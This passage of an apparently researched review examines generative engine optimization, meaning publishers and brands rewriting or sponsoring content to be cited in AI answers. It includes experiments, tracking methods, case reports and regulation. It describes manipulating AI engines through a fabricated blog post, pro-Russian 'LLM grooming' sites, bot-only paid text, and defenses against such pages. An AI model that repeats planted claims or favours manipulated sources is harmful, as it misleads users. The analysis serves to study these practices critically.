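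Sources change more over longer periods. Martinez summarizes an audit by Kirsten and colleagues (2026) of 4,706 queries in the United States and Germany. After two months, the pages cited in AI Overviews overlapped with the earlier ones by 18%, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. Ordinary rankings are therefore a steadier target, but they are a poor guide to AI citations, because 53% of the websites cited in the overviews were missing from the first ten ordinary results and 27% from the first hundred.

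### What a visibility score leaves out

More runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a bad choice of questions. Schulte and colleagues started from popular search terms and took their prompts from the related questions that Google displays. Sielinski had ChatGPT write the queries, in ten categories such as value for money and common complaints. Both lists are reasonable guesses at what people ask, but the wording is tidier than what people type.

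Counting the results also introduces errors. The Swiss researchers found that 5.8% of ChatGPT's apparent citations in one batch pointed to a server that delivers OpenAI's images, and they removed those citations. They detected brands by searching the text for their names, and one of the brands was the running-shoe maker On. A tracker that matched those two letters inside other words would count the German word *von* ("of") as a mention of On and overstate the brand's visibility.

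The wording of prompts can distort a score even if the tracker counts perfectly, because Google shows AI overviews on 64.7% of questions but only 13.7% of trending searches overall. Suppose that whenever an overview appears, Google retrieves a museum's page 20% of the time and cites it in a quarter of those cases. The museum would then be cited in about 3.2% of question searches but only 0.7% of trending searches overall.

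| Searches in the sample | Overview appears | Page retrieved | Page cited once retrieved | Citations per 100,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions | 64.7% | 20% | 25% | 3,235 |
| Trending searches | 13.7% | 20% | 25% | 685 |

A tracker that uses only questions as searches would report nearly five times as many citations as the museum gets from a mix of searches like the trending ones. Some trackers also leave out answers that cite no sources. The museum's score would then be 5% in both rows, and it would not change if Google stopped showing overviews on most searches. At the 1% click rate that Pew found for cited sources, the 685 citations might produce only seven clicks, which the museum would have to share with the other sources.

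The reports that Google and Microsoft give site owners count real searches, so they avoid the guesswork about prompts. They can also be wrong. On June 24, 2026, another logging error lowered the AI impressions Google reported for Discover. A larger limitation is that the reports cover only the answers in which a site appeared, so the museum can't learn how often Google retrieved its page but cited another site, or how many overviews Google showed in total.

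For this reason, a website's AI impressions can rise while its visits fall. Suppose Google doubles the share of trending searches with an overview, from 13.7% to 27.4%. The museum's citations per 100,000 searches would double to 1,370 even if its page stayed the same, and this would look like a great success in its report. If the additional overviews had the effect that Agarwal and Sen measured, websites as a group would lose about 3,400 clicks on those searches, some of which might have gone to the museum's site.

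## Controlled experiments: does writing for AI answers work?

A museum that rewrites its pages for AI answers cannot tell from Google's reports whether the rewriting helped. Researchers can learn more by giving a model the same question twice, once with the old page and once with the new one. Their experiments show that rewriting can change how a model uses a page it has already received. There is much weaker evidence that rewriting brings a publisher more citations overall or more readers.

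### The experiment behind the 40% claim

Marketers' claim that GEO raises visibility by up to 40% comes from *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, the paper that named the practice. They collected 10,000 queries and reported results for a test set of 1,000. For each query, they gave the text of Google's top five results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, which wrote an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same query again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting, such as adding quotations or statistics, simplifying the language and repeating words from the query.

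Their main measure, *position-adjusted word count*, is a page's share of the words in the answer, with early sentences counting for more:

score = Σ (words in a sentence citing the page × e^(−sentence position / number of sentences)) / total words in the answer.

Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally, and the researchers rescaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100. In an answer of four 20-word sentences, the weight is about 0.78 for the first sentence and 0.37 for the last, so a citation in the first counts about twice as much as one in the last. The formula assumes that people pay more attention to the start of an answer, but the experiment involved no readers.

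Before any rewriting, the selected pages averaged 19.3, close to the 20 that an even split would give. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2, a gain of 7.9 points, or 41%. The other four pages together lost the same 7.9 points.

Later writers have misreported these figures. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026), a study of British gambling brands, attributes the 40% gain to citing sources and a 22% gain to quotations. In the original experiment, citing sources produced a 27% gain. The 22% figure comes from a smaller test in which the researchers uploaded the pages as files to Perplexity, a commercial answer engine.

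Aggarwal and colleagues got their most striking result when they added citations to all five pages at once. The page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1%, while the first lost 30.3%. They took this as a sign that GEO could help small sites compete with large companies, but the two percentages apply to different starting shares. If the first page began with 30 points and the fifth with 8, the first would still lead by about 21 to 17. A small site would also have to reach Google's top five to benefit.

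The experiment could not show whether an engine would find the rewritten page, because the researchers supplied it to the engine. They did not measure clicks or check whether the added material was true. In one example, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" into a page about robots and jobs, with no source given for the number, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

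### The same methods on newer models

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran the methods on the same test queries with two newer models. The table gives the change in position-adjusted word count, calculated from the scores in the two papers.

| Rewriting method | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | gpt-oss-120b (2026) | Llama 3.3 70B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +10% | +12% |
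| Add statistics | +31% | +15% | +11% |
| Improve fluency | +28% | +9% | +6% |
| Cite sources | +27% | +8% | +6% |
| Add technical terms | +18% | +7% | −3% |
| Repeat query words | −8% | +2% | +7% |

Most of the gains are less than half their original size. Newer models may respond less to these edits, but Sourirajan and colleagues also used a different model for the rewriting, which may explain part of the difference. The 2023 ranking of methods would have been a poor guide three years later. Repeating query words, for example, which the 2023 paper dismissed as outdated, now helps slightly on both models.

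The effects also vary widely between pages, which the averages don't show. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the nine fixed methods failed on nearly half of the cases tested, and introduced a system that chooses a method to suit each page. In the rerun by Sourirajan and colleagues, that system raised visibility by 40% on gpt-oss-120b and 33% on Llama. Sourirajan and colleagues' own system, which also reads the competing pages, raised it by 63% and 46%. Elaborate optimization can therefore still have large effects on a page that the model has already received, even though the simple tips now have much less effect.

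These gains came with lower faithfulness to the original source. An LLM judge scored untouched pages 8.29 for faithfulness, pages with added quotations 5.08 and pages from the best-performing system 4.90. Sourirajan and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations or numbers. They point out that any departure from the original lowers the score, whether an added quotation is real or invented. But a model that adds quotations without looking them up has to recall or invent them, so an editor would have to check every one.

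### Why the gains shrink when everyone joins in

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach more broadly, on two tasks with three domains each. The model either recommended retail products, video games or books, or answered questions from general web pages, news articles or debate texts. The researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after a rewrite. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain showed a statistically significant gain, all for recommending retail products or video games. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked in any domain, and several moved retail products down by about half a place.

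The best result came from putting a summary written for the model at the top of a product description. This moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, but most (61%) did not move, while 26% rose and 13% fell.

Puerto and colleagues then let more sellers use the same method, and the average gain shrank toward zero. With a measure based on rank, it has to. If a model ranks ten products, their ranks add up to 55 before and after any rewriting, so when all ten sellers adopt a method, the average change is

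(55 − 55) / 10 = 0.

This would be true even if every description had become far more useful to shoppers. The zero therefore shows that sellers as a group can't gain rank, not that the rewriting was worthless.

It also doesn't mean that sellers will stop. Suppose the summary gives a product the same advantage over each rival without one. A gain of 0.36 places against nine rivals is 0.04 places per rival, which gives the following pattern.

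| Sellers using the method | Gain for each user | Loss for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | – |

A seller ends up 0.36 places better off by switching than by holding out, however many others have switched. Once all ten have switched, nobody has gained, but anyone who switches back will lose 0.36 places. Sellers face the same trap in Hu's model of attacks on search engines, except that here the method may be perfectly honest.

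Sourirajan and colleagues observed something similar with five competing pages. An untouched page scored 20.03 when its rivals were also untouched, but averaged 17.99 across tests in which between none and four of them had been rewritten. When all four rivals had been rewritten, a page that used one of the simple methods scored higher than it would have if left untouched, but still below 20.03.

*E-GEO* (2025) tested product listings rewritten by a model that did not know what shoppers would ask, which is a realistic restriction. According to Martinez, ten of the fifteen initial rewriting methods had no effect or made the ranking worse, while instructions the researchers had improved through systematic testing did better. The candidate products stayed the same throughout, so a listing could fall in the ranking but could not drop out of the search.

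### When the engine has to find the page

Most GEO experiments share that limitation, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by using a small search engine built on 171,003 web pages. One program finds passages that match the query, another picks the best ten, and GPT-5 mini writes an answer from them. For each of 2,700 queries, the researchers chose a page that had reached the model, rewrote its main text without reference to the query, put it back in the index and searched again.

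Averaged over ten rewriting methods, pages did worse at every stage after they were rewritten. The share that appeared in the first 20 search results fell from 58% to 53%. The share among the ten that reached the model fell from 100% to 84%. The model cited 47% of them, down from 50%. One reason is that the rewriting replaced ordinary words with rarer ones, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating", while people still searched with the ordinary words.

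A page that is less likely to reach the model can still be more likely to earn a citation once it gets there. The overall citation rate is the product of the two:

before: 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50

after: 0.84 × 0.56 ≈ 0.47.

An experiment that supplied the pages directly to the model would have measured only the rise in citation rate from 50% to 56%, and the rewriting would have looked successful. But the rewriting also made pages 16% less likely to reach the model. Their citation rate once there had to rise by 19% to make up for that, and it rose by only 12%. The contrast is greater for AutoGEO, a system that learns its rewriting rules from an engine's past choices. Only 58% of its pages still reached the model, which cited about 67% of those, or 39% of the total.

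The rise to 56% may not be due to the rewriting, because the pages that survived the search may have been stronger to begin with. The 16% loss is also probably an overestimate, because Kim and colleagues started only with pages in the top ten. A page in twelfth place that a rewrite would have lifted never entered the test, and even random reshuffling would look like a loss. When they edited only titles, headings and other descriptive fields, 17% of pages dropped out of the top ten, although these edits had raised the share of pages in the first 20 search results from 58% to 71%.

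In the first search, rewriting reduced a page's chance of appearing in the top 20 results by 9% when the search matched words, but by only about 2% when it compared meanings. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final loss larger, with citations falling from 77% to 68%. Shopping was the only subject in which every method reduced citations, even though Puerto and colleagues had found their best results in retail. They had supplied the products to the model, while Kim and colleagues made the pages compete for a place in the search results.

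Kim and colleagues used their findings to design a method that puts key names and numbers in the descriptive fields and the main claim at the start of the text. The method raised citations from 50% to 58%. They tested it in the same environment the findings came from, so the gain could well be smaller in an independent test.

### What wins the first citation

In *What Gets Cited* (2026), Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar tested 18 features of a page on six models in 252,000 trials. They gave a model two versions of a product review that differed in one feature and recorded which version it cited first. They used invented brand names so that fame could not influence the choice. In 86% of answers the model cited only one source, so the other version usually got no citation.

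Relevance to the question and position in the list mattered most. Models almost always chose the version listed first when only the order differed. A stated price and a recent date also helped. Vishwakarma and colleagues write that all four features had odds above 100 to 1 in every model, but in their own results the odds for a stated price were about 6 to 1 with GPT-5 Mini and 8 to 1 with GPT-5. Splitting dense text into organized sections made little difference.

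The results on trustworthiness should worry editors. In all six models, confident wording had a larger estimated effect than internal consistency. For GPT-5.2, the odds imply that a confident version beat a heavily hedged one about 83% of the time, while a consistent version beat one that contradicted itself only about 64% of the time. The hedged text was exaggerated, describing a vacuum cleaner that "might possibly deliver cleaning", so a normally cautious sentence might do better. Evidence for a claim also helped, but finding it may take days, while a writer can delete a qualification in seconds.

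Vishwakarma and colleagues, who work at the software company Sprinklr, turned the results into a checklist for marketers. The checklist's quick improvements include adding prices and updating dates. In the experiment, the researchers changed dates without changing the facts, so an editor could follow the advice without rechecking anything.

### One website's referrals

Evidence from live websites is scarce. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied Glasp, their own company's website, where people highlight and share what they read. In January 2026, they began changing a section with hundreds of thousands of pages that answer questions about YouTube videos. They turned titles into questions, rewrote summaries as short answers, merged duplicate addresses and created pages that AI crawlers had requested but that didn't exist.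 They did not change the rest of the site.

Between January and May, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold across the whole site, 6.1-fold on the changed pages and 3.5-fold on the unchanged ones. The growth on the unchanged pages was presumably because more people were using ChatGPT to find websites. Dividing 6.1 by 3.5 leaves a factor of about 1.75 that this general growth does not explain.

These multiples depend heavily on the dates chosen, so a supplier could truthfully advertise very different figures. From December to May, visits to the changed pages grew 19-fold and visits to the untouched ones grew 4.6-fold. From the worst day in January to the best day in May, visits to the whole site grew 38-fold.

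Watanabe and Nakayashiki therefore fitted a model to 47 weeks of data. The changed pages had already been gaining on the others by about 2.7% a week before January. Allowing for that trend, the model estimated a sudden jump by a factor of 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.54). The researchers then ran a placebo test, looking for jumps on various earlier dates as if the changes had happened then. The largest placebo jump was slightly bigger than the real one, and the test gave a p-value of 0.16. The site's visits fluctuated so much that a jump of this size could fairly easily have appeared without any changes.

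Even if the jump is real, it may come more from the new pages than from better writing, since a site with more pages has more chances to attract visitors. The untouched pages also served different purposes, so they are an imperfect comparison. Watanabe and Nakayashiki acknowledge that leaving a random selection of pages unchanged would have given a clearer answer.

Martinez found one other field result of this kind, an industry report of 20% more traffic than a control group after a large deployment. The report doesn't adequately describe how large the groups were or how the company assigned pages to them.

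### What a publisher can expect

The experiments measure different things, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an answer draws on a page, Puerto and colleagues measured how early the model cites it, and Kim and colleagues measured whether the model cites it at all. A page that the model quotes at greater length but still cites third has improved only on the first measure. The 2023 rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is in scores that already account for position, so Puerto and colleagues are wrong to explain the disagreement by arguing that the 2023 gains largely disappear once position is counted.

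Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that experiments also differ in how much they let a method change a page. A method that may rewrite the whole page and add new facts will probably beat one that may only append a sentence, even if the second has the better algorithm. The paper proposes that every test specify which parts of a page a method may edit, how it may edit them and what it must preserve. The last condition matters most to institutions. A public health agency whose doctors must approve every claim, for example, has little use for a gain that depends on adding new ones.

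In tests by Puerto and colleagues, rank in the material given to the model had a much larger effect than any rewrite. Moving a retail product to the best position gained it 2.77 places, compared with 0.36 for the best rewriting method. They conclude that traditional search optimization remains essential, but when the Reuters Institute asked news executives about their plans for its 2026 report, more intended to cut that work than to expand it. The researchers could move the product up the list themselves, while a publisher may need years to achieve the same thing on Google. The tests therefore don't show that an hour spent on search ranking brings a better return than an hour spent on rewriting.

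Most institutions will probably gain little for themselves from simple rewriting. On newer models, the common methods add perhaps 10% to a page's share of an answer, if the page reaches the model and competing pages stay the same. Few people click on cited sources, so even a much larger share may bring a newspaper hardly any readers.

If statistics help a page get cited, careless publishers have an advantage, because they can have a model make up a figure while a newspaper has to find one and check it. Researchers would need to compare true statistics with false ones to learn whether engines favor good sourcing or only its appearance. Cautious institutions face a similar problem with hedging. A health charity might win more citations by changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk", but the change would fail Martinez's test that qualifications must survive a rewrite.

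Some of the changes that did well would also help readers. Shoppers want to know the price, and most people prefer an answer in ordinary words near the top of the page. In the case studies by Kim and colleagues, pages did better in the second stage of the search when the answer came early, and worse when new material strayed from the question. So an institution with neglected pages could benefit from a GEO project.

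An institution could test this by rewriting a random half of its pages, but it would need a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the citation rate from 50% to 47%, the change Kim and colleagues found, a simple comparison would need about 4,400 independent results in each group. Even detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 400 in each. A large retailer can manage that, but a museum with 60 pages can't, because asking more questions about the same pages doesn't produce independent results. The museum will probably have to rely on suppliers' case studies.

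## Case reports: what institutions have changed for AI assistants

Many institutions have changed how they work without waiting for good evidence that the changes help. Trade reporters described some of these changes in 2025 and 2026, mostly by interviewing the people in charge. They usually reported what an institution did and what its managers thought answer engines reward, but seldom whether the changes worked.

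### Licensing, blocking, suing and optimizing

A news publisher can license its articles to AI companies, block their crawlers, sue them, or optimize its pages to appear in AI answers. Large publishers often do several of these at once. The New York Times licensed articles to Amazon in 2025 while it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In the summer of 2026, the Times and 16 other news organizations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked a federal court for sanctions, according to Digiday's *AI visibility is becoming publishers’ newest currency*.

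To block a crawler, a publisher names it in a file called robots.txt, which the crawler's operator can ignore. The web data company HasData found that 56.4% of news publishers block at least one AI crawler. Research cited in Search Engine Journal's *How Publishers Can Monetize AI Visibility* puts the share at about 82% among top news sites. The gap may come from differences between the two samples, but a large publisher that hopes to sell a license also has more reason to stop giving its articles away.

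Some publishers block AI crawlers only from their best work. Stefan Betzold of BCN, a company that sells advertising for three German publishing houses, said that a publisher might let crawlers read routine daily news but block them from exclusives and paywalled investigations. If many publishers do this, AI answers will be based on the reporting that is easiest to replace.

Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that large licensing deals seem to be slowing down, while some buyers have begun paying publishers when their content appears in an answer. Guaglione (2026), in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*, reports that the newspaper group is testing ways to reformat its content for bots in the hope of winning more licenses. Payment per use would give publishers that depend on advertising a reason to pursue citations,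 which otherwise bring them few readers. Depending on the contract, it could also make ten short answers to common questions worth more than one investigation.

Small publishers may have no such choice. Choy Travers, co-founder of Oasy, a company in the new business of advertising to bots, argues in The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) that licensing leaves out 90% of publishers. Travers has a commercial interest in this claim because Oasy sells an alternative, but a local paper does have little to bargain with.

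### Selling influence over answers

Several publishers now also offer brands a paid service to improve how answer engines describe those brands.

Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering* reports that by March 2026, Time magazine was pitching brands a service meant to change how AI assistants describe them. Time's partner Mobian studies a brand's advertisements to work out how the brand wants to be seen. The two companies then put up to 100 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and Time scores how closely the answers match that image. Where they don't match, Time produces articles and videos for the brand, publishes them on its own platform and on YouTube, and tracks how often they appear in AI answers. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said that AI answers cite Time 30 to 50 million times a month, and his pitch to brands was "We can help you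 because of the domain authority of Time."

In June, Howard said Time was also sending articles made for brands to the stripped-down text pages that bots get in place of the normal website people see at time.com. Time was developing another product that would never appear on the public web and was "just marketing to the bots" (Ponsford, 2026, *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*). It is unknown whether any of this changes what the engines write. In March, Mobian's chief executive said it was "way too early to know".

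BCN has gone furthest in changing what its staff write. It sells brands an audit of their visibility in AI answers, followed by sponsored rankings, reviews and comparisons in some of about 300 magazines and websites, including Chip and the German edition of Elle. Betzold told Digiday that the team now designs some of these articles mainly for AI systems and is learning "how to write for a bot" (*How a German publisher JV is turning LLM visibility into a premium*). The same team writes more emotional, story-driven sponsored articles for people. BCN charges premium prices. It measures visibility, citation rate and sentiment because AI answers don't yet produce reliable clicks.

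*The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* (Davies, 2026) describes 12 to 15 tests that the newspaper has under way in the United States, Britain and Australia. Staff list prompts that a brand's customers might type, record which sources the AI engines cite, and write sponsored articles where they see an opportunity. The Daily Mail reported that one personal finance brand's visibility across the chosen prompts rose from about 50% to nearly 75%, and that the engines cited the sponsored content for most of those prompts. Carly Steven, who runs the project, said answers may be harder to influence where government or medical sites dominate the citations.

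The citations suggest that the sponsored articles contributed to the rise. But Steven described only one early test out of a dozen or more, and a publisher preparing to launch a product is likely to talk about a success. There was also no comparison with a similar brand that had bought no articles, which would have shown how much of the rise came from changes in the engines. The Daily Mail chose the prompts and then wrote articles to suit them, so the score may not hold for other questions customers ask.

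Publishers that sell this service also need to show that engines favor them. Howard said the analytics firms' figures are too inconsistent to compare, so Time relies mainly on its bot traffic, which is higher than that of 98% of the nearly 7,000 publisher sites in one company's network. But bot visits are a weak proxy for influence, since engines retrieve many pages they never cite. A site can also rise in this ranking because its rivals have blocked the bots.

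Any influence a publisher sells can disappear quickly. According to *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026), ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. BCN tells brands to expect results over weeks and months. A brand that signed up before such a drop could follow all of its publisher's advice and still vanish from the answers. Mic's video views vanished in a similar way when Facebook changed its feed.

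### The cost to independence

A magazine's recommendation is worth citing because its staff could have recommended something else. Suppose 80 of every 100 products a magazine recommends are good. If it adds 50 paid recommendations and only half of those products are good, the share of good products falls to 105 of 150, or 70%. An AI engine that can't tell the two kinds of recommendation apart should give all 150 less weight, including the 100 that nobody paid for. Otherwise, its users get worse advice. Advertisers' products may be better than this example assumes, but the magazine collects its fee whether or not they are, and the loss of trust may spread to magazines that sold no recommendations.

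The newsroom also acquires a conflict of interest. Mobian examined 750 brands and found that 17% of AI citations were either factually wrong or out of line with the brand's positioning. Correcting the factual errors would help everybody, but accurate reporting can also conflict with a brand's positioning. If Time's reporters found that a carmaker had hidden a brake fault, answers based on their story would lower the score that Time's commercial staff were trying to raise. None of the executives mentioned any pressure on reporters, though they were unlikely to disclose it to advertisers.

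Publishers have sold sponsored articles for decades, with labels and separate staff. The label works because readers see it next to the article, but an answer engine may use a sentence from the article without the label. Mobian's chief executive said it was unclear whether AI systems weight sponsored content differently from journalism.

Many of the pages that AI engines cite already had commercial ties. GetCited, whose author sells article placements, examined 106,758 citations in AI shopping answers and found that 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties (Rijo, 2026, *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*). The 86% in the headline is a share of answers, not pages, and may describe nearly the same situation. If a quarter of cited pages have such ties, an answer that cites seven pages has about an 87% chance of including at least one.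 Affiliate links also compromise a review less than sponsorship compromises an article, because the publisher can often earn a commission whichever product the reader buys.

Publishers have a financial motive to go further. *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026) reports that visits from ChatGPT to other websites jumped 157% overnight on May 7, 2026, and that many of the extra clicks went to brands' homepages. Pachal argues that publishers supply the credibility behind ChatGPT's recommendations. If a magazine's review leads ChatGPT to suggest a laptop and the user clicks through to the manufacturer, charging the manufacturer is one of the few ways the magazine can still earn money from the review.

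### Companies that rank themselves first

Companies can also write the recommendation themselves instead of going through a publisher. A software firm might publish a list of the ten best accounting programs with its own at the top. This makes some sense, because engines search for such pages. In a large sample described by Rijo, ChatGPT added the word "best" to about 15% of the search queries.

The lists have reduced some companies' visibility in Google search. Lily Ray, a search consultant, said in July 2026 that a Google search update on January 20 had hurt more than 70 companies, many of which published very similar self-promoting content. Ray argued that when so many companies use the same tools and techniques, Google can easily recognize the pattern and demote them together. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, the Telegraph's SEO director, adds in Search Engine Journal that such a list advertises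 every competitor it names. But Ray was collecting companies that had lost visibility, so her count doesn't show how many others published similar lists without losing any.

Public relations firms take a slower route, trying to get their clients mentioned on pages that AI engines already cite. At an advertising festival in June, Isabel Perry of the marketing company Dept told publishers that they account for 84% of AI citations. As Ponsford notes, the analytics firm Muck Rack had attributed 84% of citations to "earned media", coverage that a brand neither owns nor pays for, and only 27% to journalism. Perry therefore overstated publishers' share about threefold.

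Much of the remaining earned media comes from people who work without an editor. Time told a large car company that YouTube channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers influenced AI answers about it more than its own website did. People who run channels that small may welcome contact from a carmaker's press office and are unlikely to have a policy on accepting gifts.

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little support an AI engine may need to repeat a claim. Germain published a blog post with invented facts, including a claim to be a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated the inventions as true, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). After the BBC published the story, OpenAI's and Google's answers changed. Gizmodo's *You can hack ChatGPT to become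 the world's best anything* reports that an AI Overview then replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating.

Germain chose a subject that no other page covered. The test therefore shows that an engine may present a claim from a single unsupported page as fact, but not that one page could outweigh thousands of others on a subject such as vaccine safety. A correction made after the BBC reports a problem also doesn't guarantee that a small business could get a false answer about itself corrected without a reporter's help.

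### State-linked networks and missing sources

Researchers disagree about whether governments already exploit this weakness. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, the nonprofit suggested that they might be meant mainly to feed text to language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

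In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a much lower rate. Only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references mostly appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered, so the researchers attributed them to a lack of better sources, not to successful grooming.

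The choice of questions explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network was known to promote, and worded some of its prompts as a propagandist would. Its 33% is a reasonable warning about such questions, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter the network's claims. A chatbot that repeats a claim also may not have gotten it from Pravda, since other sites carried the same stories. The 5% also comes from a small set of questions, and the companies have since replaced the models in both tests.

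The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the network has shaped the models, developers need to remove its pages from their training data. If the engines cite the network because they find no other sources, the engines need to decline to answer or wait for better ones, and reliable organizations can help by publishing sooner. Neither study establishes what the network's operators intend.

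### A fact-checker that questions chatbots first

Well-documented cases of a university, health body or government agency rewriting public information for AI readers are hard to find. The nearest example is Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that has changed its routine, though not necessarily its writing. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters now ask ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim and assess the answers. They found many errors, including pictures and footage that the models wrongly placed in Iran or Israel.

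One purpose is to learn how Full Fact's articles affect the answers people get. If an answer improves after an article is published, the article may have helped, but other outlets may also have corrected the same claim. The charity could tell its own effect from theirs by also tracking claims it decided not to check.

This routine does no harm to people who read the website, and it helps them if a chatbot's mistake prompts a reporter to explain a point more clearly. It is harder to tell whether people benefit from a health page rewritten for AI. A hospital could find out by asking patients to use the old and new versions and testing what they understood, which citation counts don't measure.

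### Google's rules

On May 15, 2026, Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in its AI features. In it, Google tells site owners that they don't need to rewrite text for AI systems, split it into small pieces or create special files for bots, which it says its search doesn't use. Google adds that seeking inauthentic mentions around the web helps less than people think. The same day, it clarified that its existing spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026).

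Some services that publishers sell come close to what those policies forbid. One policy forbids third-party content that a site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well. Google exempts sponsored articles meant to reach the publication's own readers. BCN would struggle to claim that exemption for articles designed mainly for AI systems, but it could argue that the articles are not third-party content because its own staff produce them.

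Google may demote the offending pages for people searching from outside the European Economic Area, and may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site for people searching from inside it. Separate ranking is milder, but it could be just as damaging for a German publisher that sells the use of its magazines' reputation, because the sponsored pages would no longer benefit from that reputation in Google's results.

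Google also forbids *cloaking*, showing search engines and people different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users. A plain-text copy of an article that anyone can read wouldn't fit this definition. Paid text that only bots receive might fit it if Google's crawler were one of those bots, but Howard did not name them. Google's rules don't bind ChatGPT or Perplexity, so a page that Google demotes could still influence their answers.

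Enforcement is difficult even for an operator that wants to enforce its rules. Li, Shao and colleagues point out in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) that a manipulated page may contain nothing false, and that the statistics and citations added to it are also typical of good pages. They trained a ranking program to prefer original pages to optimized versions and gave the answering model guidance on choosing sources. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the engine's use of honest evidence remained at 94.12% of its previous level.

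Even with such strong figures, the defense could remove more honest pages than attacks, because honest pages probably far outnumber manipulated ones. If an engine faced 100 attacks for every 1,000 honest pages it would normally use, the defense would stop about 44 attacks and drop about 59 honest pages, though other good pages could often replace the dropped pages. A more basic problem is that the program learned to penalize optimization itself, so it might also demote a charity that had added accurate statistics to help its readers.

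### What regulators require

On June 3, 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. The order also requires Google to explain clearly how it uses publishers' content, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must credit publishers visibly in AI results and give them data on how people engage with their content there, as the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* notes. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so museums have the same rights as newspapers.

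According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, Google has nine months to provide controls for individual pages, and cannot feasibly remove content that its models were trained on before a publisher opted out. Opting out may do little for a publisher's traffic. Google can still show an overview based on other sites above the publisher's link, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that people would then click less. A newspaper that opts out alone gives up its citation in the overview and probably still loses most of the traffic it was losing before. If all the major newspapers opted out, Google's answers about the news would get worse, and the newspapers could bargain with Google.

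Two weeks later the CMA added a requirement that Google rank businesses fairly, including in AI Overviews, and give them an effective way to raise concerns. The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of AI summaries, as DW reported. It is also examining whether Google's access to that content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

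These measures mainly govern what Google owes to websites. Selling influence over AI answers also raises the question of what publishers and engines owe to the people who read those answers. British and EU consumer law already prohibits paid articles that don't make the payment clear. A publisher can comply by labeling its page, but someone who reads only ChatGPT's summary may never learn that a bank paid for the advice.

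### How common these practices are

Published cases show that these practices exist and sometimes what managers hoped to gain. They are a poor guide to how many institutions have adopted the practices, because trade reporters look for companies doing something new and executives with a product to sell are glad to talk. In June, for example, Howard said that Time's service had "really taken off" and, in the same answer, that there had been about half a dozen inquiries.

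Digiday's *Despite the hype, publishers aren’t prioritizing GEO* describes a mostly skeptical industry. Reporters rarely devote an article to a publisher that has decided to do nothing, or to one that tried a GEO project and quietly dropped it. Companies that pay for favorable coverage without disclosing it have good reason to avoid reporters. A researcher would have to choose publishers at random and ask each for its advertising price list to estimate how common the sale of AI influence is.

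## Simulations and corpus studies: retrieved pages and training data

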